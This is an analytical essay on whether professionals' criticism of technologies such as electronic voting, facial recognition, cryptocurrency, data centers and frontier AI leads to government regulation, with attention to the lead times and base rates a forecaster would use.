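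| Dill's testimony, January 2003 | California's decertifications, August 2007 | 4 years 7 months |
| Dill's testimony, January 2003 | Georgia's replacement law, April 2019 | 16 years 3 months |
| RAND's study of physicians, October 2013 | Cures Act, December 2016 | 3 years 2 months |
| RAND's study of physicians, October 2013 | Medicare's new rules, January 2021 | 7 years 3 months |

Some of these intervals would be even longer if measured from Mercuri's earlier proposal or from the first physician's complaint about computers. A forecaster at the time would not have known which warning would later be treated as the starting point.

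More precise signals appeared closer to each policy change. ALPAC's membership was public two and a half years before its report, and included two researchers who had lost faith in the field. Bowen won election as a skeptic nine months before the decertifications, and the Senate committee approved its health-records provisions ten months before the Cures Act became law. A forecaster could have followed these formal political steps without reading any of the complaints. The earlier criticism would mainly have helped the forecaster choose which committees and elections to watch.

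### What three successes leave out

This section includes all three cases because policy changed. It leaves out cases where professionals complained and policy didn't change, so it can't show how often complaints lead to policy change. Three government responses would be a rate of 50% if professionals had turned against six technologies, but 5% if they had turned against 60, and the three histories would be the same either way.

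The mechanisms these cases share have the same weakness. Governments fund many technologies with demonstrable faults, and most never face a review like ALPAC's. Experts also attacked cryptocurrency and facial recognition, but policy on both took a different course.

Comparing the American states would partly solve the problem, because all of them heard the computer scientists' warning and some ignored it for years. A researcher could record which states used paperless voting machines in 2003, what their officials knew, and when each state acted. The comparison would include governments that did nothing as well as those that responded, though it would still cover only one technology.

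## Cases in which policy ignored or reversed the professionals' criticism

Technologists also campaigned against cryptocurrency and the race to train ever-larger AI models, but governments mostly ignored them. Their campaign against police use of facial recognition won restrictions, which governments later partly reversed. Comparing these cases with machine translation, electronic voting and health records gives some idea of when professionals' criticism changes policy.

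### Cryptocurrency

In June 2022, 26 computer scientists, software engineers and other technologists sent 12 congressional and committee leaders the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022), which urged them to be skeptical about cryptocurrency. The signers included Bruce Schneier, the security expert who had also written about California's voting machines. Stephen Diehl, a software developer who helped organize the campaign, writes in *Congressional Letter Campaign* that the organizers expected a few hundred signatures and got 1,700. Diehl took this as confirmation that most technologists distrust blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. But 1,700 is a small share of the world's millions of programmers, and those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

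The letter's signers based their case on the design of blockchains, which add records but never change old ones, so nobody can reverse a fraudulent payment. They also pointed to ransomware, scams, carbon emissions and the risk of runs, in which everyone tries to cash out at once. Outsiders could check some of these complaints, but no test in 2022 could have settled the signers' conclusion that the technology would "remain forever unsuitable" as a foundation for large-scale economic activity.

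The letter's signers asked Congress not to give the industry a "regulatory safe haven". They proposed no law of their own because, Diehl explains, software engineers aren't necessarily experts on banking regulation or tax. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quotes Diehl calling the letter "counter-lobbying". Senator Cynthia Lummis had just proposed a bill. Diehl thought industry insiders had written it and considered even the "extremely poor status quo" far preferable. Diehl predicted that the bill would die in committee, and it never became law.

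The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, and a jury's later conviction of its founder for fraud, seemed to prove the critics right. Yet on July 18, 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created a legal framework for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The act passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *The GENIUS Act of 2025* (2025). Kim and Suderman (2025), in *Trump signs new stablecoin regulations into law*, called it a major milestone for an industry that had spent heavily to build its legitimacy and political power.

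The industry had wanted regulation. *Coalition Support Letter May 16* (2024), which supported a different cryptocurrency bill, accepted that the bill would bring new compliance burdens but argued that "regulatory clarity" was better than the status quo. Someone who read the technologists' letter in 2022 and forecast a federal cryptocurrency law within four years would have been right for the wrong reason. A forecast of regulation has to specify whether the new rule will restrict a technology or help it spread.

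The GENIUS Act addresses some of the critics' concerns. Issuers must disclose their reserves every month, and customers have priority over other creditors if an issuer fails, according to *GENIUS Act Ushers in New Era for US Stablecoin Regulation*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Both rules address the risk of runs. But the government was far less skeptical than the letter had asked it to be. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, finished its rule under the Act in October 2026. Its press release, reproduced in Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026), celebrated the US as "the crypto capital of the world". The rule and the Act both take effect on January 18, 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

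### Facial recognition

Critics of facial recognition began with measured errors. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a police database, but the audit raised the question of whether matching software was also less accurate for some groups. That June, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police.

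In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and Boston and Portland later passed similar restrictions (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. These were company decisions, not regulations, and police could still buy from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI.

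Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. These bans were a real success for the critics, but only about one in 850 of the country's roughly 19,500 municipal governments had passed one. Many of the others are tiny and have no use for the technology. Even so, a forecast that a given city would not pass a ban was almost always right.

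Some of the bans were also weaker than they sounded. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of them. Officials in six of the cities said loopholes effectively let police get facial recognition results from others, such as state and federal agencies or private companies.

#### The reversals

Virginia ended its ban on local police use of facial recognition in July 2022, a year after approving it. New Orleans partly reversed its ban the same month, less than two years after passing it. The city council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software for 39 violent crimes if a judge approved, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

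A Reuters story in Carrier Management (2022) gives three reasons for the change: rising crime, more lobbying by developers and better software. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the two years before. In Virginia, the original ban had passed through a process that limited developers' input, and the next year their lobbyists were prepared. All three happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most. The crime argument doesn't seem to have depended on evidence that the software worked. The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, said that the New Orleans police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence.

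The improvement in the software matters most for forecasting because it weakened the critics' evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition, had found large gains in accuracy across the industry. Tests by the Department of Homeland Security found little variation by skin tone or gender, although another federal agency reported that major tools still failed disproportionately on African Americans. Virginia's new law allowed software that scored at least 98% in a NIST test with minimal variation between demographic groups. The law also banned real-time surveillance and barred police from using a match as probable cause in a warrant application.

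A complaint about a measurable fault can therefore lose its force once developers fix it. Computer scientists' objection to paperless voting kept its force because no software update could give voters a paper record. So did the objection to facial recognition as surveillance, since a more accurate system is better at surveillance. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared Virginia's accuracy test to fighting police brutality by checking that the gun isn't racist.

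#### The position in 2026

New bans became rare after the reversals. Biometric Update counted none in 2022 or 2023. That count is slightly too low, since the same outlet's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* describes a near-total ban on government use that Anchorage, Alaska, passed in 2023.

Local governments acted again in 2026. In February more than 60 residents attended a hearing in Milwaukee, where police admitted that they had kept using facial recognition while drafting a policy on it. Less than 24 hours later the police chief banned the technology until the policy was complete (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). The lead time was one day from the hearing, but residents had been speaking against facial recognition in large numbers since the previous year. In May, Erie County, New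 York, banned businesses from using facial recognition after a disclosure by the supermarket chain Wegmans (Maung, 2026, *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*).

The complaints had changed since 2018. Some Milwaukee residents still cited higher error rates for Black people, but much of the testimony was about what the federal government might do with the data. They had reason to worry. Immigration agents were using an app that draws on more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes a second app, for local police who work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), that stores each photo for 15 years. Its likely users are officers in a program with about 1,300 agencies, more than 50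 times the number of cities that had passed bans by 2021.

Congress has not stopped this. Two bills would restrict the technology, but neither has become law. In February, four Democrats introduced a bill to ban the immigration agencies from using it (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal). In September, lawmakers revived a broader moratorium on federal use (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

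In New Orleans, the use of facial recognition has not closely followed the law. The city passed its 2020 ban after police admitted hiding their use of the technology from the council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). After the partial reversal, the city became the first in the US known to have a live facial recognition network, which can track people as they move around. The nonprofit Project NOLA runs it using about 200 cameras on private property. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that the police superintendent paused the network's real-time alerts to officers in April 2025 because they might be illegal. But Project NOLA kept sending tips to police and doing searches for state and federal agencies.

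A council member proposed an ordinance to make the arrangement official, then withdrew it that August, citing a need for further study (Axios, 2025, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). A year later New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig (2026) in the left-leaning outlet Truthout. A forecaster would have had to specify which of these events counted as a success for the critics, and as of what date.

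### The 2023 pause letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not stop all AI research or apply to systems already on the market.

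The early signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total passed 30,000. It is hard to say how many were practitioners. The institute described the signers as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders" in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In *The Pause Letter*, a retrospective on the institute's site, Aguirre (2024) said more modestly that they included leading AI experts and industry executives.

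No laboratory paused after the letter. *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead" six months later. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI, a new company to build such systems, less than four months after it appeared. For at least one prominent signer, then, stated concern was a poor predictor of behavior, as it is for developers who distrust AI tools but use them daily.

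After the pause had failed to happen, Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". If that was his expectation, the letter should be judged by its effect on politics, but any organizer would have had a reason to emphasize other goals by then.

The institute claims that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Axios similarly reported that the debate had deepened public unease and made it more normal to express serious fears about AI. The letter got attention, but its separate effect is hard to measure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and GPT-4 eight days earlier, and either could have caused both the letter and the wider concern. Aguirre himself said the letter "represented" a concern that was already widespread and growing fast.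 Pew had found more concern than excitement as early as 2021.

A generous scorer could still give the letter partial credit for a binding order that President Biden issued seven months later, in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests to the government. But it did not require a pause, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

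The institute later organized a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The letter drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but Congress has not enacted such a prohibition. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so a signature may be weaker evidence of alarm than the resignations from AI companies in 2026.

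### What separates the cases

The table compares the three campaigns with the three that policy eventually followed. "Organized opposition" means groups working against what the critics wanted.

| Case | Concrete fault | Official tester | Public money at stake | Organized opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Slow, inaccurate and costly | National Academy of Sciences committee | Yes, research grants | Weak | Most funding ended |
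| Electronic voting | Insecure, with no paper record | State reviewers | Yes, equipment purchases | Vendors | Paper records, after widely varying delays |
| Health records | Hours of data entry | None at first | Yes, subsidies and Medicare fees | Weak; the main physicians' lobby backed the critics | Simpler rules, while use grew |
| Cryptocurrency | Some, but the main claim was general | None | Little | Well-funded industry | A law the industry wanted |
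| Facial recognition | Unequal error rates | NIST, which later found improvement | Yes, police budgets | Police and vendors | Local bans, then partial reversals |
| Pause on AI training | None yet; the risk lay in future systems | None | Little | AI companies | No pause |

The campaigns over cryptocurrency and the pause letter least resemble the successful cases, because neither could give officials a specific fault to test in something the government was buying. Critics of facial recognition could point to such a fault, with an official tester and public money at stake, and their criticism did lead to bans. These conditions may help critics get a response from government without making it last.

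Opposition alone doesn't explain the difference, because Diebold also disputed the case against its voting machines. It may matter more whether officials who accepted the criticism had another way to do the same job. Human translators could replace the translation programs, paper ballots could replace paperless voting, and physicians could keep electronic records with simpler notes. But a ban on facial recognition took a tool away from the police without replacing it, which was hard to defend once crime rose.

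The number of signatures doesn't help forecast whether policy will follow professionals' criticism. The cryptocurrency letter had 1,700, the electronic voting petition 5,500 and the pause letter more than 30,000, but only the voting petition was followed by most of the changes its signers requested.

Six cases are far too few to establish any of these explanations. For example, public money was at stake in all three successes and one of the three failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. But a random choice of four of the six cases would include all three successes one time in five.

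Having another way to do the same job fits better, since it applies to all three successes and none of the failures. Three cases chosen at random would match the successes exactly only one time in 20. But the idea came from looking at the outcomes, and many other conditions could be tried. Someone who tested 12 irrelevant conditions, each present in three random cases, would have the same 46% chance of at least one lucky match as the Swiss study did with its 12 comparisons.

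The grouping is also a matter of judgment. At the end of 2021, facial recognition would have counted as a success, making four successes and two failures. A historian who counted Biden's order as a result of the pause letter would also class that campaign as a success that was later reversed. All six cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample of the technologies that professionals have complained about, most of which never drew a national campaign.

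## Data centers and frontier AI law in the United States, 2024 to 2026

Data centers and frontier AI (the most capable models) are easier to compare than campaigns from different decades, because the same public was skeptical of both in the same years. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, in which 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centers and 76% thought so about AI. By then, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data-center construction, while Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Demand for regulation was almost equal on the two issues, so it can't explain why governments treated them differently.

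### Opposition on Reddit

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, searched Reddit for "data center" and similar terms and kept 798 posts and their 102,328 comments after filtering. Two people with engineering backgrounds labeled 300 of the posts by hand and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. A language model then labeled every post, and its kappa with the two people averaged 0.66. Unlike most studies of posts about AI, this one measured stance toward physical projects that governments can refuse to permit.

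The model labeled 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no stance. Opposing posts drew 43,946 comments, 8.5 times as many as favorable ones, because there were about 2.6 times as many of them and each drew on average 3.3 times as many comments (179 compared with 54). But the researchers did not label the comments, so even comments defending data centers count toward the opposition's total if they appear under an opposing post. Posts with no stance drew more than half of all the comments. These figures are therefore better evidence of salience than of how many people oppose data centers. Polls are a better guide to the level of opposition. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country, and even more opposed having them in their own communities.

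Discussion on Reddit grew quickly. Only 151 of the posts date from 2024 or earlier, while 243 come from the last weeks of the collection, in December 2025 and January 2026. Reddit's search may favor recent posts, but Google searches for "data center" also rose sharply in 2025. Koyama and colleagues found that the weekly gap between opposing and favorable posts widened over 86 weeks, which they describe as a widening divide in opinion. But because the number of posts grew, the gap would have widened even if opinion had stayed the same. At a constant ratio of 2.6 opposing posts to each favorable one, the gap is 16 posts when 10 are favorable and 160 when 100 are.

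The data are hard to use in a forecast because the researchers counted news of a rejected data center as a post against data centers. Suppose residents of a county post 10 complaints a month, the county board rejects a project, and 15 people share the news. Opposing posts rise from 10 to 25 that month although nobody has changed their mind, and monthly data would show a surge of opposition that the rejection itself caused. A forecaster would have to remove these posts, but Koyama and colleagues don't report how many there were.

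The phrases that drew the most engagement in opposing posts came from only three news stories. The first was about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new AI data centers, so people were reacting to a politician who had already taken a position. The second was about a Wyoming facility that would use five times as much power as the state's residents. The third was about IBM's chief executive doubting that spending on AI data centers would pay off, which does little to help predict whether a county will refuse a permit.

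The collection also includes posts about Canada and Britain, and the researchers did not sort it by place. A forecaster would need to know whether online discussion comes before or after formal opposition, and the researchers suggest that future studies link local posts to permit records to find out.

### Local opposition came first

Dated records of local disputes allow a rough version of that test. The best-known count, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reports that opponents blocked $18 billion in projects and delayed $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch has a commercial reason to make the opposition look serious because it sells its research,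 including a $2,500 report on the second quarter of 2025.

Two projects account for $38.7 billion of the $64 billion. One is a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, that opponents were fighting in court. The other is a $14 billion project in Arizona, whose developer withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. The definition of "delayed" is also broad enough to include projects that later won approval, such as one that Santa Clara, California, approved after a five-month delay. Because almost any dispute that delays a project counts as a success for opponents, the list can't be used to measure how often opposition fails.

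The list is still useful for dating events. The table combines it with Koyama and colleagues' data and the later state actions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Planners in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely defer a project that neighbors opposed |
| July 2023 | Cascade Locks, Oregon, cancels a project after voters recall two officials who supported it |
| May 2024 | The developer withdraws the $14 billion Arizona project |
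| November 2024 | Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, remove the last council members who backed an Amazon project |
| 2025 | Reddit posts and Google searches about data centers rise sharply |
| April 2026 | Maine's governor vetoes a statewide pause |
| June 4, 2026 | New York's legislature passes a one-year moratorium |
| July 14, 2026 | New York's governor imposes a moratorium by executive order |

Opponents had stopped all six blocked projects by November 2024, before attention rose on Reddit. A forecaster who waited for national online attention would therefore have missed the first wave of local backlash. Local petitions or complaints in neighborhood Facebook groups may have come earlier. Data Center Watch says a small residents' group is often the first sign of trouble for a project, which is plausible, but it doesn't report how many such groups formed and achieved nothing.

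At the state level, by contrast, Reddit posts rose a year or more before Maine and New York acted, so they could have served as an early warning. But they would have added little for anyone who already knew about Warrenton and Cascade Locks. And if people in every state were reading the same stories, the posts couldn't show which states would act.

The disruption grew and then eased, according to later counts in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, in its *Q1 2026* report, and in press coverage of the second quarter of 2026 listed in its *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

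| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | – | $68 billion |

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026. The value of disrupted projects fell by nearly half in the following quarter, so a forecast of more disruption based on the growth in groups would have been wrong. The total can depend heavily on a few very large projects, so the fall doesn't show that opposition had weakened.

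None of these counts measures the share of proposed projects that were blocked or delayed. If developers propose twice as many data centers, opponents can block twice as many without becoming any more effective. Delays also have causes besides opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a forecast that up to half of the world's data-center projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. Data Center Watch acknowledges that blaming a delay on opposition alone is an oversimplification.

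### From county pauses to state laws

Cities and counties acted before the states did. By August 2026, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these measures are temporary and give officials time to write development standards.

Some places paused data center development when there was no local proposal for residents to complain about. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one lasting through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Moratoriums in nearby places may predict these decisions better than the volume of local complaints, though no one seems to have tested this.

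The clearest change in state legislatures was in the kind of bill lawmakers introduced. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compares 473 bills from the 2026 legislatures with 308 from the previous few years. The share creating or increasing incentives for data centers fell from 32% to 11%, while almost 90% of the 2026 bills addressed or investigated problems. Bernard tracks legislation for Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group with an interest in the subject.

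The number of incentive bills fell less sharply than their share of the total, from about 98 to 54, and the earlier set covers several years. Much of the drop in share came from the many new bills about water, electricity and other problems. By the end of July, lawmakers had enacted or adopted 47 measures, of which 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and 12 involved collecting data or commissioning studies without restricting anyone. The 25 that imposed regulations or cut incentives were about 5% of the bills introduced, so a forecaster who treated a bill as a sign of a coming restriction would usually have been wrong, at least by that date.

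Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the legislature approved an 18-month pause on facilities above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. A forecaster could have read public opinion correctly and still been wrong about the moratorium because of a dispute over one site. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers, so a forecast of some kind of restriction based on the same opposition would have been correct.

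New York's legislature passed its own bill on June 4. French (2026), *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, quotes Didi Barrett, chair of the Assembly's energy committee, telling colleagues, "Our constituents are talking about data centers." Barrett had an obvious reason to describe the bill as popular, but her remark is still direct evidence that a legislator noticed the complaints and used them to argue for a binding rule.

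New York Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order of July 14 paused new data centers needing more than 50 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes. The legislature's bill, which has stricter rules, was still on its way to her desk on December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. By July, lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills restricting new data centers, and New York's order was the only statewide moratorium.

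Republicans have acted too. In the summer of 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on connecting data centers to the grid, along with an audit.

### Frontier AI in Washington

Congress has been more willing to protect state AI laws than to write federal ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI rules from the 2025 budget bill. This fits the polls, in which majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. But the vote only preserved existing powers, and senators who disagreed completely about how to regulate AI could support it.

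President Trump then tried to discourage state laws by other means. His executive order of December 11, 2025, called for a uniform federal policy that would override conflicting state rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the White House had delayed an earlier draft amid opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans, and the final version added limits to the proposal. Federal policy was moving away from regulation while most Americans wanted more of it.

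Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in the Trump administration's AI policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Administration officials had spent the previous months dismissing national security risks from AI. In June, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government early access to their top models. Just Security explains that the administration could have made this access compulsory only by using an existing law or getting a new one from Congress.

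On June 12, the Commerce Department used existing export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The models were available again on July 1. PYMNTS reported that the government also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

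The June 12 order was binding, so it counts as a regulatory move, but there is little evidence that public mood contributed to it. The reported reason was security, and Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". The public had disapproved of AI for years without any such order, and most of the rise in the share of Americans calling AI a political priority came after August. Public mood could still have played some part, since an unpopular industry is an easier target and the administration's private discussions aren't public. A forecaster who followed the models' hacking abilities would have had about two months' warning from the Mythos announcement, while one who followed complaints would have had no particular reason to expect an order in June.

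The government's powers remained unclear after the models returned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and reports that the administration finalized it in early August but declined to publish it. The center is a liberal policy institute that frequently criticizes Trump. Forecasters can hardly score predictions about unpublished rules, so they would do better to predict something visible, such as whether a company delays a release at the government's request.

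#### The resignations

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

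These complaints come from practitioners with unusual access to the technology, and making them demands more of a person than signing an open letter. But they don't identify a fault that officials can check as easily as one in a voting machine or a translation invoice.

Lawmakers took two steps before the resignations, so the resignations can't have prompted them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish reports on their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The most visible response from the White House was a meeting on September 29, after which Trump said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution"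 to police themselves, which is a promise by companies rather than a regulation.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

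None of these is law. It is too early to call the resignations a false alarm, because even the fastest historical case, California's response to paperless voting, took ten months. Anyone who predicted a federal law by December should still count that forecast as wrong, and set a new deadline before looking at further news.

### Why governments treated the two issues differently

Comparing levels of government gives a clearer picture than comparing the two issues as a whole:

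| Level | Data centers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and counties | Pauses in most states | Little power over how companies build models |
| States | 16 regulatory measures by July 2026, and New York's order | Laws in California and New York on safety plans |
| Congress | No law | No law |
| President and agencies | A voluntary pledge on electricity costs | Export controls for 19 days, and a "voluntary" framework |

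Congress had passed no law on data centers or frontier AI, but states had acted on both. Whether a law passes therefore seems to depend at least as much on which level of government is deciding as on what people are complaining about. In 2025 California and New York enacted laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. Bernard counted 43 federal bills on data centers, of which only 14 proposed new regulations, and none of the 43 had become law.

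The number of governments that can act also affects how strong the backlash looks. If each of 1,000 cities and counties has a 5% chance of pausing data center construction in a given year, about 50 will do so, and newspapers will describe a wave. If Congress also has a 5% chance of passing an AI law each year, it will pass one about every 20 years. Public anger could be having the same effect on each of these governments. To compare the two issues fairly, a forecaster needs the share of governments that acted rather than the number.

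A data-center developer often needs new zoning or a permit, so opponents can win by persuading one board to refuse or delay approval. An AI company generally needs no permission to release a model in the United States, so its critics have to get a bill through the House and the Senate and past the president. A defeat at any stage leaves the company free to continue.

The Great American AI Act shows how many groups can block a federal bill. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but worse than no bill as written because it overrode the states. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*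 (2026).

Data centers' local effects probably explain why states have passed more legislation on them than on frontier AI. A data center can affect a particular household's water supply, electricity bill and noise level, and the homeowner knows which official to call. In Koyama and colleagues' study, 43% of the opposing posts were mainly about water and power use, and 34% about siting decisions and secrecy. A frontier model's possible harms are spread across the country and may lie in the future, so no legislator's district is especially affected.

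Complaints about AI can also produce rules that never mention AI. Bernard notes that dislike of AI motivates some opponents of local data centers, but that the state bills leave AI out almost entirely. By contrast, at least 13 of the 43 federal bills refer to AI in their titles. Someone who wants to slow AI down may find it easier to oppose a data center than an AI model, and a count of only "AI laws" would miss the resulting rules.

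Lobbying might help explain why Congress has done less than local governments. Aton points out that companies would have to lobby hundreds of local governments to stop the pauses, whereas in Congress they can focus their money and staff in one place. But bills also face the most obstacles in Congress, so the comparison can't separate the effect of lobbying from the difficulty of passing any law there.

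### The midterm elections

In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centers that voters in ten states decided on November 3, 2026. Voters favored restrictions everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, including complete bans in Granville and Urbana and bans on facilities above 25 megawatts in Defiance and Sunbury. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, puts the number of states at 13.

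Data center opponents won 40 of 41 ballot measures, but these communities are not a random sample, because opponents have most reason to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win. Some of the measures, including several in Illinois and one in New Jersey, were also advisory, so their results are not binding. For communities that already have a restriction on the ballot, though, this is a high base rate, and a forecaster can use it without reading any posts.

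Several winning candidates campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, after power bills became an issue there. But Democrats did well generally in November, and voters cared most about the cost of living, so it is hard to say how much data centers contributed. Six weeks before the election, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

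The results for frontier AI are harder to interpret because AI regulation was never on the ballot. The nearest substitute is the record of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto and AI industries' groups spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White, a longtime critic of the crypto industry, counted nine losses for the side these groups backed in the twelve competitive races with results by November 4. Much of the money spent on the losing side went into Brown's race, where crypto groups were the main spenders, so the totals are poor evidence about AI.

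AI groups put most of their effort into the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis of campaign finance records, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. AI investors and executives back one of them, Leading the Future, while the other, Public First, supports AI regulation. The networks spent $21.3 million of that total for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York legislator. Bores, the best-known opponent of AI in the race, lost. A forecaster who expected voters' dislike of AI to elect him would have been wrong, although the spending may have changed the result.

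The industry did worse in November. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future lost its biggest general election bet and that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That may be true, but Republicans were also losing many races that had nothing to do with AI. A fair test would compare the candidates the industry supported with similar candidates it ignored.

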